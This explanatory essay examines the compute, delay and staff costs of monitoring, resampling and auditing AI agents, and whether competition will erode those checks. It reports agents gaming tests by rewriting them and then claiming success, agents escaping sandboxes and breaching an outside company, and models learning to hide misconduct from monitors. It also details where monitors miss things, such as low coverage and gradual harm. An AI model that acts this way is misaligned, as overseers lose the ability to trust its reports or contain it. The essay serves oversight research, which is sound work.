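# The cost of monitoring, resampling and auditing AI systems, and whether developers keep paying it under competition

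## What the checks are, and why competition might remove them

External checks on an AI system are measures people apply to a model from outside, as opposed to habits that training builds into it. The term covers monitoring (another model or a person reviews what the system does), resampling (the operator draws several outputs for the same step instead of one) and auditing (a planned examination of a model, its logs or a company's safeguards). These checks add computing, delay and staff time, together called overhead, and a company whose rivals skip them has to decide whether to keep using them.

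Most of the concern is about AI agents. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out with a tool such as a file editor, command line or web browser, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. An agent can take eighty actions before anybody looks, whereas a chatbot's answer usually does nothing until someone reads it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that thorough testing before release does little to solve this, because nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and comprehensive tests of multi-step behaviour cost too much for most businesses that use agents. So some of the checking has to happen while the agent works. This became more of a practical concern in 2026, when developers' own agents caused several security incidents.

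### One coding task, step by step

In an invented example, a payroll company finds that its software rounds overtime pay wrongly, and an engineer gives the bug to a coding agent. The company that trained the agent's model is the developer, and the payroll company, which uses it, is the deployer. The agent runs the test suite, a set of small programs that compare the software's answers with the right ones, and two tests fail. It edits the rounding function and runs the suite again, and one test fails. At step 14 of about 40, the agent can either work out what is still wrong or rewrite the test so that it accepts the wrong answer. Either way, the engineer gets a message that all tests pass.

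Real models take the shortcut. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that subvert tests in coding tasks. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by means its designers did not intend. The engineer could in principle catch this by reading everything, but OpenAI considered it impractical, perhaps impossible, for a person to review ten thousand or more lines of complex code written by a more skilled programmer. The idea is therefore to have a second model do the reading.

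That second model, the monitor, gets a transcript of the engineer's instruction, each action and each result. Where the developer makes it available, the transcript also includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that a reasoning model writes out in ordinary language before it acts. In trusted monitoring, the monitor is a model that its operator believes is safe, often a weaker one than the agent, and it is used to flag suspicious actions. A weaker model is easier to trust and often cheaper to run, but it may not be able to follow what a more capable model is doing.

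How well these checks work depends on the agent as well as the monitor. Monitorability is how easily a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example that a model which states its intention to cheat in its chain of thought is more monitorable than one that doesn't. If the payroll agent leaves that intention out, the monitor has only the edit to judge by, and an edit to a test file can be legitimate because tests are sometimes wrong.

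It also matters whether the monitor reads step 14 at all. Coverage is the share of a model's activity that a monitor reads. If the operator sends the monitor one task in twenty, picked at random, coverage is 5%, and even a very good monitor will most likely not read the payroll job.

Under synchronous monitoring, the software holds the edit back until the monitor has approved it. Under asynchronous monitoring, the edit takes effect, the agent goes on to step 15, and the verdict comes a minute or an hour later. A late verdict on a bad edit to a test is nearly as useful as an early one, because the engineer can undo the edit before the new version ships, but a late verdict on a command that deletes the payroll database may be worthless. The choice depends partly on how fast the monitor runs. IT Brief Australia noted in a March 2026 article on OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents that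 a faster system could eventually allow checks before the agent acts.

Having a large model read every step of every task is expensive, so operators often build a cascade, in which a cheap check runs on everything and costly checks run only on what it flags. The cheapest first check in use is the activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states (the numbers inside the network as it produces each word). *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, explains that a probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has already computed those numbers. In the payroll task, a probe might correctly flag step 14 and wrongly flag step 6. A reviewing model then reads both passages, drops step 6, and sends step 14 to a stronger model or a person. The outline of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) follows this pattern, going from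 activation probes to a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and then a human response. The obvious weakness of a cascade is that anything the probe misses never reaches the costly checks. OpenAI partly addresses this, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, by also reviewing a random sample of the activity that the probes don't flag.

To resample step 14, the operator would ask the model for that step again, say four more times. If four of the five proposals repair the rounding function and one rewrites the test, the operator can spot the odd one and use one of the others instead. This helps only if the model makes the bad choice occasionally, because if all five proposals rewrite the test, none will stand out. Developers also resample steps from past sessions to measure models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a method in which a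 model continues a recorded coding session from a given point while a separate language model simulates the tools' replies. In both uses, somebody has to pay to generate the step again.

Audits typically take place after the job is over. One kind uses the log to trace how a test came to be changed, whether the monitor flagged the change and whether anyone answered the alert. Another examines the model itself, for instance by giving it hundreds of made-up payroll bugs with tests that are hard to pass and counting how often it cheats. OpenAI has automated some of this with auditor agents, which alter a task, observe how the model responds and adjust the next attempt. Outsiders can also audit the company's safeguards, as two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system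 in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher for a three-week review, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and that OpenAI received a 61-page report.

The checks described so far don't change the agent itself. Alignment is a property of the agent, the extent to which it does what its developer and users intend when unsupervised. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* stresses that alignment concerns motives, not knowledge. An aligned agent might fail to fix the rounding because the problem is too hard, but it would report the failure whether or not it was monitored. A misaligned agent might know how to fix the rounding but rewrite the test instead. The alignment tax is what a developer loses in capability, money or time by making a model aligned. For example, training might take months longer, or the agent might stop to ask the engineer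 a question when a less scrupulous one would continue.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists security as a safeguard separate from monitoring and alignment. Security limits what a system can reach, for example by running the payroll agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no route to the real database. Some people would rather rely on such limits than on monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (2026) that limits alone only work against failures that someone has predicted. That seems right, though a good sandbox reduces how much damage an unread step can do, and so how much checking is worth paying for.

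### Three costs and who bears them

The computing cost is the easiest to see. Each monitor is a model that somebody has to run, and the cost depends heavily on how often it runs. If the forty steps of the payroll task are of equal length, a monitor that rereads the transcript from the start at every step processes about twenty times as much text as one that reads the finished transcript once. Software that can reuse earlier processing reduces the extra computation. Delay comes from holding actions back, waiting for a reviewer, or stopping work while someone investigates. Staff time includes that of the engineers who build the system, the people who answer its alerts, the auditors, and everyone who has to talk to the auditors.

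One of these burdens can lead to another. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its staff to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false, so having too few people to answer alerts would delay research.

Who bears these costs depends on where the agent is working. During training and internal use, the developer bears all three and has no customer to bill for them. The delay does the most harm here because it holds up the next model.

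Once the developer serves customers, it still runs the monitors, but it can pass the computing cost on in its prices or absorb it in its margin, and customers bear any delay. The staff cost can also shift to customers. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's monitoring of outside use does not routinely pass flagged cases to the company's own reviewers. Where the system supports this, the monitoring can pause the conversation and give the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams, who then have to read them.

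The deployer pays for any checking the developer doesn't do. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. The bank has to store and process the agents' logs, which becomes impractical if it keeps every reasoning step and tool call, and other companies hold some of the records. It also has to run models that look for failures as they happen. When one of those models flags a possible compliance violation, someone who knows banking has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, so the bank can't simply hire more people to sort alerts. In software, the reviewer is often the engineer who delegated the task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of 17 people who use coding agents, treats both watching an agent live and reviewing its output afterwards as work in its own right. That work takes staff time, which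 deployers buy agents largely to save. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), effective oversight can add significant cost and also undermine the agent's ability to work on its own, which is the main thing the buyer is paying for.

### The worry, and the reply to it

The basic worry is that the firm that checks bears the cost, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on others. Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs $1 per task and stops one bad edit in 10,000 tasks. That edit would have cost the payroll company $4,000 in corrections and the workers on its clients' payrolls $16,000 in missing wages. Checking all 10,000 tasks is worthwhile overall, because it costs $10,000 and prevents $20,000 of harm, but the payroll company bears the whole cost and saves itself only $4,000.

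That would be true even of a monopolist. Competition adds race pressure, the incentive to cut cost or delay because a rival may gain customers, money or a technical lead. A firm with no rivals might pay the missing $6,000 out of caution or decency and hardly notice, but the expense matters more when a competitor charges less for the same service. Delay matters to developers as much as money does. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that each week a company holds back gives rivals a week to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. She is writing about slowing AI development in general, but a check that delays a release by a week has the same effect. It doesn't help much if everyone sees the problem, because firms that agree about a danger can still fail to act together. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie,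 2025) counts such coordination failures, along with race dynamics, among the things that make every AI risk worse.

The reply is that checks also protect the firm that pays for them. If the payroll company ships the wrong rounding, it faces angry clients and perhaps a lawsuit, and its engineers spend a week hunting for a bug they thought they had fixed. If its own loss is $12,000 rather than $4,000, self-interest alone justifies paying for the check. The developer has its own reasons to check, since an agent that fakes test results is a poor product, and one that breaks things during training damages the developer's own systems first. OpenAI concedes that its requirements slow model releases but maintains that they give it more confidence to proceed safely. Srikumar and Nguyen draw a lesson from cybersecurity, where monitoring always costs more to build after a breach than before one. On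 this view, a rival that skips the checks only delays the expense.

Both sides could be right about different checks. Competition is unlikely to remove a monitor that catches broken code, because it mostly protects whoever pays for it. A monitor that watches for rare disasters harming people outside the firm and its customers is much more likely to be dropped. Even if it would pay for itself in the long run, the firm bears the cost every day and sees the benefit perhaps once in several years, so a firm that drops it can look better run than its competitors for a long time.

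The risk that competition will remove these checks depends largely on their overhead. If checking adds a cent to a ten-dollar task, developers gain little by dropping it, and the argument above is mostly theoretical. If it adds several dollars, or delays each task by an hour, they have a real incentive to cut it, and the question is whether developers and deployers keep paying under pressure from rivals, deadlines and budgets. Work on alignment might hold up better under that pressure. A model that leaves the test alone when nobody is reading needs less checking, and a company in a hurry cannot switch that behaviour off as it can a monitor. But the developer has to pay the alignment tax to get such a model, under the same competitive pressure, and needs some way to find out whether it has succeeded, which requires at least some monitoring, resampling and auditing.

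## The computing cost of monitoring, and how far it has fallen

The computing overhead of a single monitor depends on how much of the agent's work it reads and on how its cost compares with the agent's:

overhead = coverage × (monitor's cost per task ÷ agent's cost per task)

Suppose the payroll agent uses $1.00 of computing on each task, and having a monitor read all of its work costs another $0.20. If the operator monitors every task, the overhead is 20%. Monitoring one task in twenty reduces the overhead to 1%, but then 19 out of 20 bad edits go unread, so a low overhead figure means little without the share of tasks monitored.

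A cascade can combine low overhead with full coverage. Its cost per task is:

cascade cost = first check's cost + (escalated share × second check's cost)

The escalated share is the fraction of tasks that the first check sends on to the second. If the first check costs $0.01, the second costs $0.20 and the escalated share is 10%, monitoring costs $0.03 per task, an overhead of 3%. The operator pays for the first check on every task, so its price has a large effect on the total. If it cost $0.07, the total would be $0.09, with more than three quarters spent on the first check.

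### When the monitor rereads everything

In the 40-step payroll task, a monitor that rereads the transcript so far at every step processes about twenty times as much text as one that reads each step once. The added overhead depends on how the operator pays for that text and on how much the agent itself costs to run.

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript, of which the agent writes 300 and its tools return the rest. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and developers charge for them. In this example, the agent's model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, while the monitor's model costs $1 per million read. These prices are invented, and the calculation leaves out the monitor's short verdicts.

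A monitor that reads the finished transcript once reads 40,000 tokens, which costs 4 cents. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript so far after every step reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 40,000, for a total of 820,000 tokens and 82 cents. Over n steps, it reads n(n + 1)/2 times the length of one step, so a task with twice as many steps costs about four times as much to monitor.

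Before each step, the agent also rereads everything that has happened so far, which comes to 780,000 tokens over the task. Including the 12,000 tokens it writes, the agent costs $4.20 to run. The rereading monitor adds about 20% to that, and the percentage would stay near 20% on a longer task because both costs grow at about the same rate.

Prompt caching changes both bills, because the provider keeps the processed form of text a model has already read and charges less to reuse it. The table assumes that reused text costs one tenth of the normal price.

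| | No caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own cost | $4.20 | $0.87 |
| Monitor reads once, at the end | $0.04 (1%) | $0.04 (5%) |
| Monitor rereads after every step | $0.82 (20%) | $0.12 (14%) |

Caching cuts the rereading monitor's bill by a factor of seven, but its overhead only falls from 20% to 14% because the discount also lowers the agent's bill. The overhead of the single reading rises from 1% to 5%, even though the monitor costs no more. Published overhead percentages can therefore differ a lot because of the agent's cost alone.

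### What the published figures measure

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) reported that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches, which adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else (16 ÷ 84). Safety reasoning here means running an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which judges whether content breaks a written policy. The 16% is a peak, as OpenAI says it often starts a launch with stricter policies and relatively heavy use of compute, then adjusts as it learns about the risks. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews, so the 16% does not measure the compute needed for a large model to read everything.

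The other well-known figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated that the company's first classifier system for stopping jailbreaks added 23.7% to the cost of running the model it guarded. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to produce harmful material despite its safety training. The system used two classifiers, which are models that only sort text into harmful and harmless. One checked what users sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other checked Sonnet's replies. Both were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, with extra training on synthetic examples.

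The researchers calculated the 23.7% from Anthropic's list price per token for each model, using 1,000 random exchanges from Claude's traffic. The average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. Input made up about 97% of the tokens, and the classifiers read all of it once, so the figure mostly reflects how much cheaper Haiku was than Sonnet. An earlier prototype's classifiers were built from Sonnet and would have cost far more.

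*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gives a figure of about 25% for Haiku filtering Sonnet. The earlier paper paired the same two models, and the 25% figure comes right after a citation of that paper, so it is probably the same estimate rounded and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system that the company described in January 2026 adds roughly 1% to computing "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". But Anthropic's month-long trial in December 2025 used traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus was the larger and more expensive line of models, so the same classifiers would be a bigger percentage of Sonnet's cost.

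OpenAI's 16% and Anthropic's figure of about 1% measure different things, so they don't show a steady fall in computing overhead. OpenAI's figure covers many kinds of harm, includes images and video, and comes from its most demanding launches, while Anthropic's covers text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fall from 23.7% to about 1% is more informative because Anthropic was doing much the same job in both cases.

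### Where Anthropic's saving came from

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four successive systems and reports the compute each uses relative to the paper's version of the first-generation system. The third column below converts those figures, assuming that 100 corresponds to the original 23.7%.

| System | Relative cost | Share of guarded model's cost | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
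|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 23.7% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 35.6% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last line gives 0.8%, which is consistent with "roughly 1%". The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the four systems didn't all guard the same Claude model and the first-generation system in this comparison used a smaller output classifier than the original did. Still, nothing in the paper suggests that the 1% is exaggerated.

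The second system was a step backwards on cost. Some answers look harmless until one reads them next to the question, so the researchers replaced the two separate classifiers with one that sees both sides of the exchange. This worked better but cost half as much again. (Anthropic's announcement calls this a 50% increase in compute, meaning 50% more than the earlier classifiers, and not 50% of the cost of running Claude.)

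The researchers then built a cascade in which a small classifier read every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, that used three times as much compute per exchange. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, matching the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

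So they replaced it with an activation probe. Because a probe reuses the guarded model's computation, the first term of the formula falls almost to zero. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of an open Google model that they take to have 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. A probe that uses every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe also escalated less traffic, about 5.5%.

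These numbers make it possible to split up the fall. If the small-then-large cascade cost 27.8 and amounted to 0.43 of the larger classifier, that classifier on its own would have cost about 64. Sending it 5.5% of traffic, with a free first check, gives 3.5, exactly the figure in the table. The path from 150 to 3.5 then looks like this:

- A newer classifier and more efficient software took the cost from 150 to about 64.
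- Putting a small classifier in front took it to 27.8.
- Swapping the small classifier for a probe would have taken it to about 6.4 at the old escalation rate.
- The lower escalation rate took it to 3.5.

For the first item, the paper reports a threefold saving from the new classifier, while this arithmetic gives 2.3. The order of importance is still clear enough. Reusing the model's own computation gave the largest single saving, and it helped only because a cascade was already in place.

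Using less computation doesn't seem to have made the system less secure, at least for this job. People whom Anthropic paid to attack the probe-based system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious breach in about 198,000 queries. The researchers also found that the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. The breach rates in the table are uncertain because the second row is based on two breaches and the last on one. Security probably didn't get worse, but the table can't establish that it doubled between the third system and the fourth.

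Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also went beyond probes by retraining just the last layer of a large model as a classifier, which shared the rest of its computation with the original. This classifier was assumed to add about 4% to the large model's compute, and it did slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the large model. The performance of their best probes fell between that of separate classifiers using 2% and 9%. The compute figures for the reuse methods are partly illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' designs secret. The tests used prompts from people who were attacking other classifiers, so an attacker who knew about the probe might do better.

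A probe also needs access to the model's internal states. Developers have that access, as does anyone running an open model on their own machines, but a business that uses the agent through a developer's service normally doesn't. If the payroll company wants its own check, it has to pay for a second model to read text, and its overhead will be closer to the 23.7% than the 1%.

### The same approach at Google

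Google DeepMind achieved similar savings when monitoring for a different danger, requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise these requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They note that having a comparably capable model read everything could double the cost of serving users. Their probes cost over 10,000 times less than a language model used as a classifier.

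They also built a cascade, with a slightly different rule from Anthropic's. A very low or very high probe score settles the case, and the language model checks only the cases in between. With Flash as the second check, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the reduction in cost is more certain than the improvement in accuracy. The work led to the use of probes in the public versions of Gemini.

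The probe that the researchers selected had a weighted error of 2.6%, against 2.0% for Flash. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This is reasonable for a public service, where nearly all requests are harmless, but it means that two monitors can have similar weighted errors even if one misses many more attacks. When the harmful purpose emerged over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26% of attacks and Flash missed 14%.

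Long prompts also caused errors. On prompts mostly longer than 900,000 tokens, a simple probe that averages its score over the whole text missed 99% of attacks, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average. The selected probe, which scores the text by its worst short stretch, missed 3%. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. So a probe can handle long inputs with little compute if it is designed for them. Harm that emerges gradually is still harder to detect, and it is closer to what an agent produces over a long task.

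### Can judging an agent's intent be as cheap?

All of these filters look for kinds of content that somebody has already described. Anthropic's classifiers learn from a written list of forbidden and permitted content. A classifier trained on any such list would miss the payroll agent at step 14, because rewriting a test isn't forbidden content. Whether the rewrite is cheating depends on what the engineer asked for and what the earlier test runs showed.

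One difficulty in training probes to detect intent is finding examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues could train on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, because a model can write such prompts from a description. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes probes that follow whole agent runs and predict which will fail, so that the operator can stop them early. The training labels are automatic, because the environment records whether each run succeeded. Such labels would not help a probe detect intent, and might do harm. The payroll agent that rewrites the test ends with all tests passing, so an automatic label would record its run as a success.

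*Doomed from the Start* also includes a formula for when such a probe pays for itself:

number of runs to break even = one-time data cost ÷ (saving per run − monitoring cost per run)

Suppose collecting the runs and training the probe takes as much compute as generating 50 million tokens. If stopping early saves 4,000 tokens on an average run and running the probe uses the equivalent of 500, the operator breaks even after about 14,300 runs. A big developer gets there quickly, but a small deployer may never do so, and no operator breaks even if monitoring uses more compute than it saves. A monitor for intent would save compute only if it happened to stop useless work, so its operator would usually not recover the compute used to collect the data and would have to justify it by some other benefit. The paper also does not measure the compute needed to run the probes on live servers. In this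 literature, "almost free" often refers to a count of operations, and the engineering around the probe can cost more than the probe.

A cascade also saves less when its first check escalates more cases. *StepShield* (2026) describes a cascade that monitors agents for going beyond their instructions. Fixed text-matching rules, which cost nothing, settle 74.2% of steps. The other 25.8% go to a language model at $0.0003 each, so 1,000 steps cost about 8 cents instead of 30. That is cheap, but the cascade escalates nearly five times the share that Anthropic's probe does. It therefore cuts the cost by a factor of four, while Anthropic's cut it by a factor of eighteen compared with using its larger classifier on everything. The 74.2% also includes every step on which the rules gave a confident verdict, and some of those verdicts may be wrong.

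The cascade formula underestimates the cost of monitoring long tasks because it assumes that the second check reads only what the first one escalates. A filter can judge one exchange at a time, but a monitor that has to judge intent at step 36 also needs to read steps 1 to 35. In the earlier example with caching, if a free first check flags every fourth step, the second monitor eventually reads all 40,000 tokens at full price and rereads 180,000 at a discount, for about 6 cents. The overhead is 7%, half of the 14% for checking every step, although only a quarter of the steps triggered a check.

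An overhead of 1% may still be possible. If the first check flagged only one task in twenty, and the second monitor then read that whole transcript once, the average overhead in the same example would be about 0.2%. It is unclear whether a check on intent that uses little compute can be that selective without missing most of what matters. OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents already starts with probes, so at least one developer thinks this approach is worth trying.

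Evidence from text-based monitors suggests it will be hard. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts, allowing each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. That is 200 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's filter refuses. At that rate, the better monitors caught well over 90% of harmful transcripts. But when the agent refused a harmful request as soon as it could have acted on it, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of cases on most of the models tested. Their flags seem to depend partly on how alarming a conversation sounds, and a first check with the same flaw would escalate a lot of harmless work.

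### What a weaker monitor misses

An operator who finds all this too expensive can show the monitor less or use a smaller model.

Pramod and colleagues measured how a monitor's detection rate changes when it is given less of the agent's history. A monitor given only the agent's current message caught 78% of transcripts in which harm built up over many requests. One that used the whole history to judge the agent's current action caught 94%. When the harmful instruction came from outside the conversation with the user, the figures were 82% and nearly 100%. In the payroll example, giving the monitor the whole history at every step costs 12 cents with caching, against 4 cents for the latest step alone. Paying three times as much to catch 16 or 18 more harmful transcripts in every hundred seems worthwhile if the harm is serious, though an operator who looks only at the bill wouldn't see that benefit.

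Giving a monitor more to read did not always improve detection. A monitor that read the full history but judged the content of the conversation rather than the agent's action did little better than chance at detecting harm from outside instructions. Another design used two model calls per step, one to extract relevant quotations and one to judge them, and caught about as much as the single-call version. Its first alarm came at a useful moment, after the harm had begun but before it was complete, in only half of the slowly developing cases. Most of the other alarms came too early.

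Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones consistently resisted attacks better. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compares monitors of agents and other models. Most of the monitors cost less than $10 per million output tokens, and the paper reports missed misbehaviour and false alarms separately. Some of the weakest, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters, missed a lot of misbehaviour but raised relatively few false alarms. Stronger ones such as GPT-5 Mini missed less but raised somewhat more false alarms. An operator who sees a small bill and few false alarms can therefore mistake a poor monitor for a good one.

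In the same benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, missed far less when it reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. Written reasoning adds output tokens, which usually cost several times as much as input tokens, so it uses up part of the saving from choosing a small model. Reasoning made little difference to the miss rate of the DeepSeek models in the comparison, so an operator would have to test its effect on each model.

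The overhead formula depends mainly on the monitor's cost divided by the agent's, so overhead falls when an operator keeps the same monitor but moves to a more expensive agent. The monitor is no better, and the agent's work may have become harder to judge, because more expensive language models tend to be more capable.

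## The cost in time: checking before or after, and resampling

A monitor uses about as much computing whether or not the agent waits for its result, but waiting slows the agent down. The operator chooses how much delay to accept by running checks synchronously (before a step takes effect) or asynchronously (afterwards).

### A task of 100 steps

A synchronous check adds its own duration to every step it covers:

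added delay = number of steps × share of steps checked × duration of one check

An asynchronous check adds no delay, but it leaves a period in which harm can occur:

exposure = wait until the check starts + duration of the check + time to decide + time to stop the agent

Suppose the payroll company gives its agent a larger job of 100 steps. Each step takes 12 seconds (8 for the model to write, 4 for the tool to run), so the job takes 20 minutes. A check takes 3 seconds. These durations are invented, but the table also uses two from OpenAI's systems, 35 seconds to stop an agent and 18 minutes before a person starts reading.

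| Arrangement | Added delay | After a bad step that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| Every step waits for a check | 5 minutes (25%) | The step never takes effect |
| Only the ten riskiest steps wait | 30 seconds (2.5%) | A risky step never takes effect, but nothing checks the other 90 |
| No step waits, and software stops the agent | None | The agent works for another 38 seconds, about three steps |
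| No step waits, and a person decides | None | The agent works for at least another 18 minutes, or 90 steps |

In the last arrangement, an agent that goes wrong at step 14 finishes the whole job before anyone starts to read.

The cost of a five-minute delay depends on whether someone sits idle during it. Suppose one task in 10,000 includes an irreversible command that does $20,000 of damage, so preventing it is worth $2 per task. If an engineer who costs $60 an hour sits idle for the extra five minutes, the checks use up $5 of her time, which is more than they save. If she works on something else, they cost almost nothing. Holding back only the ten riskiest steps costs at most 50 cents of her time, which is worthwhile if those steps cause most of the damage.

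False alarms can cause more delay than the checks themselves. If a flagged step has to wait for a person, one false alarm that takes ten minutes to clear adds twice as much delay as all 100 checks.

### Holding up less of the work

The operator can list actions that have to wait for a check, such as deleting data or sending files outside the company. In the payroll job, the only action on the list could be shipping the new version, which would wait until all the edits had been thoroughly checked.

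It works less well when the harm is spread over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Each of its steps could look acceptable while the sequence led to something its users would not have approved. OpenAI responded with a monitor that checks the whole sequence and can pause the session. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less. It says this did not weaken the safeguard, but it gives no figures for how often the monitor interrupted people before or after the change.

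A cascade saves time in the same way it saves computing. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that a model that reasons about each case can take longer than an ordinary classifier. If a fast filter takes 0.1 seconds per step and sends five of the 100 steps to the 3-second check, the total delay is 25 seconds instead of 300. Operators can also lower the model's reasoning effort, which gives a faster verdict but takes fewer factors into account.

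Another option is to check the answer while the model is still writing it. The only delay is then the time the check needs after the last word, which is close to zero for an activation probe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes probes that run on every token as the model produces it, so the score is ready at about the same time as the action. In principle, software could hold back only the steps that score badly and let the rest through at full speed. Checking half an answer is less reliable, though, because the second half of a command can change whether the first half is harmful.

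OpenAI mostly doesn't hold steps back for checking. NDTV Profit reports that the company's monitoring is asynchronous, partly so that training doesn't have to wait for every investigation. OpenAI also leaves a flagged sample's training reward unchanged, because a model that loses reward when its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct. Asynchronous monitoring saves time but doesn't reduce the compute needed. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it).

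### How fast OpenAI notices, and how fast it stops

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents read each session after it had ended. OpenAI said at the time that the more serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes. If those 30 minutes ran from the end of the session, a bad step early in a three-hour session could take nearly three and a half hours to reach a human reviewer.

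The September case is more informative because it happened live. During a training run, a model got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Most of the exposure came after a person knew about the problem, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

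In November, OpenAI responded with Control Room, a central service that can cut a research job off from its model. The model's output ends within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to a caching layer that handles the volume of requests. Presumably the software briefly reuses a recent permission instead of checking with the central service every time, which speeds up requests but lets a job run a little longer after the instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, the software denies every request, so an outage would hold up all the research that depends on it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitor has decided to stop the job. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many false alerts have led to a stop.

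That decision can take much longer than 35 seconds, especially if nobody answers the alert. Some critical alerts already pause the work automatically. For others, OpenAI requires staff to pause the activity if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. Diario TI's report *OpenAI* says that, as of October, the company was also developing an automatic pause for critical alerts that nobody dismisses within 30 minutes.

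Such a pause would matter most outside working hours. Because of false alarms, only alerts from frontier training (the training of the most advanced models) can trigger a call to staff at any hour, according to Diario TI. Alerts from other work trigger calls only during office hours, and those from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, trigger none. An alert at six on a Friday evening could therefore wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday. An automatic pause would stop the job within half an hour, but a false alarm might then leave it idle all weekend.

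OpenAI's published times allow a rough estimate of how long a bad step could go unstopped when people are available. For frontier training and internal Codex use, NDTV Profit reports that the reviewing model reads the agent's work at the end of each turn, when the agent hands back control, and whenever the agent condenses its history to free up space. A turn can last for hours, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Where OpenAI has switched on calls to staff, high-priority alerts typically reach them within 15 minutes, and they then have 30 minutes to clear the alerts. With checks every 30 minutes, a bad step just after one check could go unstopped for about 75 minutes, or 375 steps at 12 seconds each, plus whatever time the reviewing models need.

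In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its newer monitors running. In the replay, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff could have stepped in before the agents reached any outside service. Even with a delay like September's, staff would have had about 27 hours left before the breach.

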